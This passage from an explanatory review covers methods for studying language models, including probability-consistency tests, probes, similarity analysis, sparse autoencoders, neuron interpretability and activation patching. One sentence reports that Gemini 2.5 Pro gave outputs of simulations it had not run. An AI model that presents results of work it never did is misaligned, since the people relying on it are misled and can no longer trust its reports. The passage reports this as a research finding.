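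Current models make fewer mistakes, which leaves even less room for such gaps. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six recent models. Together they scored 80.3 per cent without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with a high level of it, and the two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. With high reasoning, the models made only 20 errors in 3,000 answers, so any effect of probability on accuracy would be hard to detect. The prediction from the training objective has been best supported where models still make mistakes, and reasoning has removed many of those.

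Researchers can also use the same Bayesian equation in reverse, to infer from a model's answers what it treats as probable before it sees any evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. No shift fits a random string better than another, so any consistent preference must come from the model. Each model favoured some shifts over others, and the favourites differed between models. Cheng and colleagues call the result a prior, but because the strings contain no evidence about the shift, their calculation is close to averaging the model's preferences. Calling the result a prior would be better justified if it also predicted the model's errors on real ciphers.

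### Testing answers for consistency

An axiomatic analysis tests a system's answers against rules for how they should fit together. For example, if a system gives a probability of 0.7 that Europe will be poorer in a given year, it should give a probability of 0.3 that Europe won't be. The analysis doesn't require a correct answer to any single question, so it can be used even for questions like this one, where nobody knows the correct probability.

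Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, put 24 pairs of events to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They asked about each event separately and about combinations, and then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero. Two of their formulas are:

$$Z_1 = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \land B) - P(A \lor B)$$

$$Z_3 = P(A) + P(B \land \lnot A) - P(A \lor B)$$

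Here $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or" and $\lnot$ means "not". In people, $Z_1$ is close to zero on average, but $Z_3$ is too high, apparently because it adds two judgments and subtracts only one. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger models were more consistent, but none was perfectly consistent.

More recent models violate the rules of probability less often. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 78 questions that Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 election about how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win various states. They asked the full set 553 times, each time giving the model the age, gender, education and home state of one of the participants. People committed the conjunction fallacy, rating two results together as more probable than one of them alone, in 58.5 per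 cent of cases, compared with 18.8 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in a state added up to almost exactly 1, while people's sums were off by 0.25 on average.

GPT-5 runs with more conjunction fallacies also had more of the corresponding errors with "or". The correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign that one mechanism produces both errors in GPT-5. A simpler explanation may be that GPT-5 makes the probabilities of opposite outcomes add up to 1. In a two-candidate race, "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is the opposite of "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri", so every conjunction fallacy about one candidate would also be an "or" error about the other.

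How an experimenter asks the questions strongly affects these results. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for sets of answers that would guarantee a bookmaker a profit. For example, if a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, the bookmaker can sell it bets on both for 1.10 in total and pay out only 1.00, whatever happens. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the sets were exploitable for nearly every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in thirty for Gemma 4. The models could apparently apply the rules when their earlier answers were in view. GPT-5 also had its seven most recent answers in view during the election questions, which may explain some of its consistency.

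A model's answers can be predictable even when they break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models about kidney disease, a game of hidden roles and the results of social-science experiments. They put each case to a model in 16 ways, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. These models also made nearly the same choices whether a decision was described as a bet, a probability threshold or a trade-off between two kinds of error, whereas weaker models often required more certainty before betting. The method allows for noise in each answer, so it can find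 an orderly pattern even in answers that are inconsistent as probabilities.

Logic provides another set of rules. An argument's validity depends only on its form, yet people are more likely to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect. "All fish live in trees; salmon are fish; so salmon live in trees" is valid, though its conclusion is hard to believe. "All dogs are animals; some animals are pets; so some dogs are pets" is invalid but has a true conclusion. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues found content effects in language models in 2024, and others have since found them across a range of logical rules.

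To measure a content effect, researchers have to vary validity and believability independently. A shared task at the SemEval workshop in 2026 did this with 960 arguments, balanced across the four combinations. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), each system's score was its accuracy divided by $1 + \ln(1 + CE)$, where $CE$ is the size of the content effect. A system therefore could not score well just by being right about arguments in which logic and common sense agree. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds arguments with nonsense content, so researchers can test whether belief helps on some problems as well as hurting on others.

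### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability is used under particular conditions. For example, a speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows English grammar. Some linguists have used the distinction to dismiss language models as mere records of performance. Millière, in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers this conclusion premature. Ku and colleagues instead use the distinction to warn that a model may fail a test because of the wording or the method rather than because it lacks the ability.

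Researchers can study a model's behaviour by measuring the probabilities it assigns to text or by asking it questions. To test its grammar, for example, they can compare the probabilities of two sentences or ask the model which one is better English. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found that answers to such questions were generally less accurate than the probabilities and didn't always agree with them. A model that answers badly may still have learned the grammar.

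Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, criticise an experiment that asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical, where "glart" can mean either a group of aliens or to please. Both are professional linguists, and they weren't sure of the answer themselves. Direct questions work better when they are about the world rather than grammar. Smolin and Wilder found that, in the best models, one stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the other answers combined.

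Developmental psychologists face a related problem, because a young child may fail a reasoning test by not following the instructions. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Michael Frank compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same ability. The more demanding tests lowered scores, especially those of smaller models. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference in ability between large and small models.

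Models and people can also be tested under unequal conditions. Earlier researchers had reported that models did worse than people at agreement in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that the people had received instructions and training, while the models had received only the test sentences. When given a short prompt with simpler examples, large models did better than the people had.

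The election experiment with GPT-5 shows how hard it is to test people and models under equal conditions. Imannezhad and colleagues gave the model the participants' instructions word for word, including a request for quick, intuitive estimates. But GPT-5 ran at its default setting, which allows a medium amount of reasoning before each answer. The election result may also have been in its training data, although the instructions told it to answer as if it didn't know who won. The results are therefore good evidence of how GPT-5 behaves by default, but weaker evidence that people are less able than the model to reason about probability. McCoy and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing the same model's performance on easy and hard versions of a task.

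Reasoning makes it harder to say what a model's competence is. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins, told models how likely each experimental result was for each family, and asked them to update the probability of each family as results came in. Without reasoning, models did this badly even when an exact formula was available. With reasoning, Gemma 4 matched an ideal Bayesian agent. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had not run, but it performed about as well as the ideal agent once it could run Python code. Reasoning and code could be said either to reveal an ability the model already had or to supply part of it, depending on whether "the model" means the network alone or the network with its intermediate text and tools.

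### When two mechanisms give the same answers

Even a fair test measures only what comes out of a model, and Pythia-1b's accuracy on agreement barely changed while the attention heads behind it did. The work on inconsistent probabilities provides an exact example of the same problem. Psychologists have two leading explanations of why people's judgments break the rules. Both assume that a person has a consistent underlying probability $\theta$ for an event and estimates it by drawing $N$ samples, such as remembered or imagined cases. In the noise theory, the person misreads each sample with probability $d$ and reports the proportion that seem to favour the event. In the prior theory, the person reads every sample correctly but moves the estimate towards one half, by an amount that depends on the strength $\beta$ of a prior expectation. The average judgments are:

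$$\text{noise: } (1-2d)\,\theta + d \qquad\qquad \text{prior: } \frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

The noise theory with $d = 0.1$ and the prior theory with $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$ both predict an average rating of $0.8\theta + 0.1$. Under either theory, an event with an underlying probability of 0.9 gets an average rating of 0.82, and $Z_3$ is 0.1 instead of zero. We therefore couldn't distinguish these two mechanisms using average ratings alone.

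Zhu and Griffiths also repeated questions to measure how much a model's answers varied, and the overall pattern still fitted both theories. They favour the prior theory for language models because other researchers have linked next-word prediction to Bayesian inference. This argument is based on how the models are trained, and their experiment did not test it.

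## How can researchers read what a model's activations encode?

Different mechanisms can produce the same answers, so researchers also study the activations a model computes while producing an answer. These are hard to interpret because each one is a list of unlabelled numbers (2,048 of them in Pythia-1b). Researchers can train a small classifier to predict a chosen property from an activation, compare the similarities among many activations with those in another system, or split each activation into parts that each seem to represent one thing.

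### Training a probe

The classifier is a probe, and the usual choice is a linear one:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation for one word, $A$ is a matrix with a row of weights for each label, and $b$ is a list of constants, one per label. The probe scores a label by multiplying each number in $h$ by the matching weight in that label's row and adding up the results, along with the label's constant. To build a probe for parts of speech, a researcher starts with text in which linguists have marked every word as a noun, a verb and so on. The researcher records the model's activation at each word, then adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the probe picks the right labels. The language model's weights don't change. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

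Probes can recover some geographic information from models trained only on text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) summarises a 2021 test in which Bastien Liétard and colleagues tried to predict the GPS coordinates of cities, and whether two countries share a border, from several language models' representations of the place names. The predictions were better than chance for every model, and better for larger models than for smaller ones.

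A high score is ambiguous, though, because the probe itself learns. If an activation preserves the identity of the current word, the probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" is an article, even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. For example, "dog" might always be 17 and "run" always 3. The model could not have learned these labels in training, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

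Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Their task had 45 part-of-speech labels.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on real labels and more than 21 points more accurate on random ones. Because it is much better at memorising, its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Selectivity, the difference between accuracy on real labels and on random ones, can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the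 second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may be due to word identity being easier to read from that layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible strategy is to memorise each word's label. This objection seems right, and it means selectivity is more useful for comparing probes than for measuring how much grammar a layer contains.

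A control also needs to rule out the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would correct the answer if researchers copied it into a run without the reasoning. Copying works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

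Even a selective probe tests only whether the activations carry information about a property, the first of Harding's criteria, and not whether the model uses that information. For example, if the activations identify each word, a large enough probe trained to predict Scrabble scores will learn the score of every word in its training set, but the model almost certainly never uses those scores to predict text. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes can give plausible results even on networks with random weights. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because a linear probe may miss a property that the model encodes in a more complicated way.

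### Comparing similarities

A probe needs labels, and much of word meaning has no agreed labels. People can more easily judge that winter is more like autumn than like summer, and similarity analysis uses judgments of this kind. Suppose a researcher records a model's activations for the names of the seasons and calculates the cosine of the angle between each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In this invented example, the model's cosines are above the diagonal, and people's ratings of the same pairs, from 0 to 10, are below it.

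| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Winter** | – | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| **Spring** | 6 | – | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| **Summer** | 2 | 7 | – | 0.60 |
| **Autumn** | 8 | 3 | 5 | – |

The researcher ranks the six pairs in each half and correlates the ranks. Only the top two pairs change places between the model and the people, so the correlation is 0.94. The researcher can make this comparison without knowing which of the 2,048 numbers matter or matching them to anything in a person's head.

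*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) applies the idea to 122 colour terms and three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. It compares the arrangement of the terms in each model with a colour space in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people, and reports a significant correspondence. One version of the test puts every term into the same sentence frames so that differences between sentences don't affect the result.

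A similarity matrix records only the relations between vectors. If a second model moved the seasons' vectors round by one place, so that spring had winter's vector, summer had spring's and so on, a perfectly regular matrix would not change. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, based an experiment on this idea, though they tested models by prompting them and did not read their activations. In the colour version, as Yetman describes it, they showed a GPT model some colour names with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour. The examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name codes from another part. In a second condition they rotated the whole space, so that every name had a new code but the distances between colours stayed the same. The right name was among the model's top three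 answers 36 per cent of the time in both conditions.

The rotation rules out a memorised table of web colours, because no such table contains the rotated codes. A model that does equally well after the rotation is using its knowledge of how colour words relate to one another, and it works out the position of the whole arrangement from the examples in the prompt. This is good evidence that the model had learned part of the conceptual role of colour words, but it doesn't show whether the model connected "red" to red things before it saw the examples.

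In the spatial version, Patel and Pavlick drew small grid worlds in text, showed models what a word such as "left" meant in some of them, and tested the models on related words such as "right". According to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, models could extend the mapping to new worlds and to words that were not in the examples.

Researchers can also apply similarity analysis to the senses of a single word, because a transformer computes a new vector for "bat" each time the word occurs. In 2020, Sathvik Nair, Mahesh Srinivasan and Stephan Meylan asked people to arrange the senses of English words on a screen, with related senses close together, and found that the distances between senses correlated with those in BERT. Unrelated senses, such as the animal and the sports equipment for "bat", were further apart in BERT than related ones, such as the animal and the meat for "chicken". This method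 gives finer information than a probe for dictionary senses could, since most dictionaries list senses without recording how close they are.

Similarity measurements are easy to over-interpret. In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) compared text-only Llama models with versions that Meta had trained further on images, giving both only text. They grouped words by how concrete people judge them to be and measured how widely the words in each group were spread. In the smaller pair of models, the spread was lower in the version trained on images, at 0.66 rather than 0.76 for the most concrete words and 0.75 rather than 0.87 for the most abstract. Roy and colleagues take the lower spread as a sign of visual grounding and say that the effect is largest for the most concrete words, but the difference in these figures is slightly larger for the most abstract words. They also measured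 the spread on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, which distorts long distances to keep neighbours together. The vision models were also larger and had seen more data, so images may not explain the difference.

### Why months form a circle

In many language models, the vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle, and the vectors for years lie on a curved line. A linear probe can also recover the latitudes and longitudes of cities from their vectors. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace all three patterns to one regularity in text.

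Their proofs concern word embedding models such as word2vec. These are older and simpler than transformers, and they learn one fixed vector per word from a single statistic, how often each pair of words appears close together. The models approximately factorise a table with entries

$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. An entry is zero if two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. For the months, Karkada and colleagues found that the entries depend almost entirely on the interval between them. March and May are associated about as strongly as August and October. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount changes nothing.

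The seasons are a small enough case to work through by hand. Suppose that each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An embedding model stores the strongest patterns in this table. These patterns are eigenvectors, lists of numbers that multiplication by the table only rescales. With the seasons listed in order from winter, multiplying $M$ by either $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ or $(0, 1, 0, -1)$ gives 0.8 times the original list. These are the two strongest patterns, apart from one that has the same value for every season. If we use the first as a horizontal coordinate and the second as a vertical one, winter is at the right, spring at the top, summer at the left and autumn at the bottom. The counts alone are enough to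 arrange the seasons in a circle in calendar order.

With more points on the circle, the patterns become sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency. If the association between two words falls off exponentially with the distance between them, at a rate set by a number $\sigma$, then with many points the size of the $n$th wave approaches

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 (\pi n)^2}}$$

For $\sigma = 1$, the second wave is about half the size of the first, and the third is about a third the size of the first. The first wave makes the circle, and the smaller ones add ripples to it. Years don't repeat, so their waves make an open curve instead. A linear probe can recover the year by adding the waves together, and each extra wave it can use reduces the error.

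These formulas matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models, although the proofs don't cover transformers. Karkada and colleagues then removed every sentence that names two months. The months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size, because the time of year affects how often many other words occur, and the months keep their order through their associations with those words. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry, with the circle as a special case, and discusses the spherical map of the night sky that other researchers have found in embeddings.

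This work offers a modest explanation for the maps that probes recover. Texts tend to mention nearby places together, so a model can acquire a rough map without reasoning about geography. How often places are mentioned together depends on where they are, so the map still carries information about the world, much as Piantadosi and Hill's comparison with the moon and gravity suggests. This explanation doesn't settle whether a model uses the circle of months, for example to work out which month comes five months after November.

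### Splitting an activation into features

Probes and similarity matrices only find properties that a researcher thought to look for. To search without a list of properties, researchers usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space and that an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-number vectors. If "dogs" is $[2.0, -0.3]$ and "jump" is $[0.6, 1.8]$, then "dogs jump" is $[2.6, 1.5]$. The sum is the same in any order, so models need something more to distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

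A sparse autoencoder tries to work backwards from the sum to its parts. It is a second network, which researchers train on a large collection of activations from the first. It has a dictionary of unit vectors $v_i$, usually many more than the activation has numbers, and it rewrites each activation $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \epsilon(x)$$

The strengths $f_i(x)$ say how much of each dictionary entry to use, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error left over. In the basic version, training minimises

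$$\lVert \epsilon(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises the total strength of the entries so that only a few are active at a time. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and try to work out what it stands for.

The dictionary's entries may not be the parts that the model uses. To rebuild "dogs jump" from separate entries for "dogs" and "jump", the autoencoder needs strengths of 2.02 and 1.90, a total of 3.92. A single entry for the whole phrase would need a strength of 3.00. Both options leave no error, so the penalty is lower for the phrase entry, even though the activation was the sum of two words. A dictionary has limited room, so only common combinations are likely to get their own entries. Researchers still have reason to check features against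 what the model does.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sparse autoencoders to ask whether a model has one representation of "plural" or a separate one for each language. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90 per cent English, and Aya-23-8B, trained to support 23 languages. They trained an autoencoder on the residual stream in the middle of each model, and linear probes for concepts such as number, gender and tense in each language. They then picked out the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe.

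Many of these features were shared across languages, with up to 50 per cent overlap for some concepts. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages that mark grammatical gender. The two models had similar amounts of overlap, so this sharing does not seem to require a balanced mixture of languages in training. Features for different concepts overlapped much less, by 13.9 per cent on average, but the overlap was 40.6 per cent for singular and masculine, which many languages express with a single word or ending, such as the French "il".

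Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features to test how much the probes relied on them. Removing the most widely shared quarter of the multilingual features lowered the Llama probes' average accuracy to 64 per cent. Removing all the multilingual features lowered it only slightly further, to 61 per cent. The probes therefore depended mainly on a small set of features common to many languages.

This result could still have reflected the probes rather than the models, so the researchers also changed single features while the models translated sentences. Strengthening one feature often changed the translation's tense, gender or number, usually without affecting the other two. But this didn't work for every concept, and they had to push features well beyond their normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a strong effect on a probe also had less effect on the text a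 model generated.

Brinkmann and colleagues point out that their method can miss a concept that a model doesn't encode along a straight line. For example, an autoencoder might divide the circle of months among several entries, and a researcher who looked at each entry separately could easily overlook the circle.

### Features or neurons?

Researchers began training a second network to interpret the first because individual neurons had seemed impossible to interpret. Brinkmann and colleagues recount that a single neuron in one small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

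Part of the case for superposition is geometrical. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold five features if they point to the corners of a pentagon. These features interfere with one another. When one is active, a component that reads a neighbouring direction picks up 31 per cent of the active feature's strength. If features are rare, two are seldom active at once, and the network can tolerate the errors. Interference is far lower in a space with 2,048 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by only about 2 per cent. Experiments with toy networks confirm that superposition can happen. Researchers generate the data themselves, so they know exactly which features exist, and small networks trained on enough rare features store more of them than they have dimensions.

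Polysemantic neurons don't by themselves show that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes how one can occur without the other. For example, two features in a two-neuron network might be perpendicular but lie along the diagonals, so that both neurons respond to both features. The network then has no more features than neurons, and rotating the axes would align each axis with one feature.

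In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's architecture. Changing the architecture, but not the network's size or training data, raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99–100 per cent. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular types, whereas superposition would lead us to expect arbitrary mixtures.

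For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90 per cent of poles had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Some apparently unrelated functions had a common history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one function and how many weak activations the auditor includes. A generous auditor can usually find some connection between two functions, so the 90 per cent figure should be tested with rules fixed in advance.

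In Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations on each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, even a vague description should be enough to tell them from random ones. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, and this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable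 damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

The first reply to include measurements was *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026). The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss within the same margin of 2.9 per cent. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. A nearly complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, however clear each one is. This result doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job, which the group has yet to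 test.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the residual stream when they fire. A neuron in a feed-forward network always adds a multiple of the same vector. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which translates internal vectors into words. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic because it fires on text about a password-cracking program and on text about the Gospels. In both cases, the lens translates its contribution as "John", which refers to John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second.

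This is probably the most direct evidence against superposition in neurons. If a neuron served several unrelated features, its fixed output should mix them, and the neuron would add that mixture every time it fired. The result depends on the lens, however, because a concept that the lens can't translate into words would not show up as a second contribution. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a single readable neuron seldom explains anything completely.

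Both sides may be partly right, because they often look at different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. The dimensions of Pythia-1b make this plausible. It has sixteen layers of 8,192 neurons, and all 131,072 neurons write to the same 2,048-dimensional stream. Their outputs have to overlap, whether or not each neuron has a single function. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the stream, so their features would not be redundant even if every neuron could be interpreted individually. Anthropic's interpretability team was still developing sparse autoencoders in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* (2026) described them as a valuable tool.

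For practical work, the choice of method also depends on whether labelled examples are available. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text without using any labels. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

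## How do interventions show that a model uses a representation?

Probes and similarity measurements can find a representation, such as the circle of months, without showing that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the model's activations and see what happens to the output. These experiments, called interventions, support stronger causal claims than correlations do. They are unusually easy to run on a neural network because a researcher can set any internal value to any number and rerun the same input.

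### Removing, adding and swapping

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which a researcher switches off a component, for example by setting its output to zero. If the model then fails at a task, the task probably depends on that component, but the component's function could be very general, as with the feed-forward network that Yao and colleagues couldn't disable without wrecking Pythia-1b. An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues, cited in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), found that some normally inactive components take over when an earlier one is removed. A component can therefore perform a function on every ordinary run and still look unnecessary when ablated.

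In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations, or strengthens one feature, as Brinkmann and colleagues did to change the tense of a translation. If the output changes as expected, later layers respond to that direction, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses it. The added vector may also take activations outside their normal range, where a model can respond in ways it never would otherwise.

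An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces part of a model's activations on one input, the base, with those from another input, the source. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's output with the stored one. If the model now predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are. Unlike steering, this method uses a value the model produced itself, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how large a change to make.

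### Adding three numbers

Interchange interventions can also test which algorithm a network follows. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$, stores the result at some location, and then adds $z$. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). The network normally outputs 6 for the base input. If the location holds $x + y$, replacing its activation with the one from the source input changes the stored sum from 3 to 9, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

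An answer of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each source number is three more than the matching base number, so replacing the sum of any two of them adds six to the answer. A source of (2, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What the location holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (2, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ | 9 | 7 |
| $x + y$ | 12 | 11 |
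| $x + z$ | 12 | 13 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 16 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 17 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs. If the numbers run from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million combinations of base and source. Suppose the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts for all of them, and also passes the same test at the location that should hold $z$. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition for any network $\mathcal{L}$ and algorithm $\mathcal{H}$:

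$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $I \leftarrow i$ is an intervention that sets some internal states $I$ to the values $i$, and $\tau$ translates the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating the result (the left side) must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm (the right side), for every input and every intervention.

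Large networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. IIA depends only on information that affects the output, unlike a probe's accuracy. The location for $x + y$ might also encode some information about $z$ that a probe could read, but if the network never uses that information, swapping it does not change the output.

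Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the addition example on GPT-2 small, which they fine-tuned until it could add any three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ from 1 to 10 without mistakes. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In the layers between, $x + y$ fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because the model processes text from left to right, so $z$ can't affect how it processes $y$. But none of the partial sums fitted completely. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs, and they propose explanations that combine several algorithms, each covering some of the inputs.

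So the obvious algorithm was only partly right, even though the model's answers were all correct. One hypothesis scored 100 per cent at every layer, but it included only the total that the model holds and none of the steps leading to it. A high score means little if the hypothesis explains almost nothing about how the network reaches its answer.

### Learning what to swap

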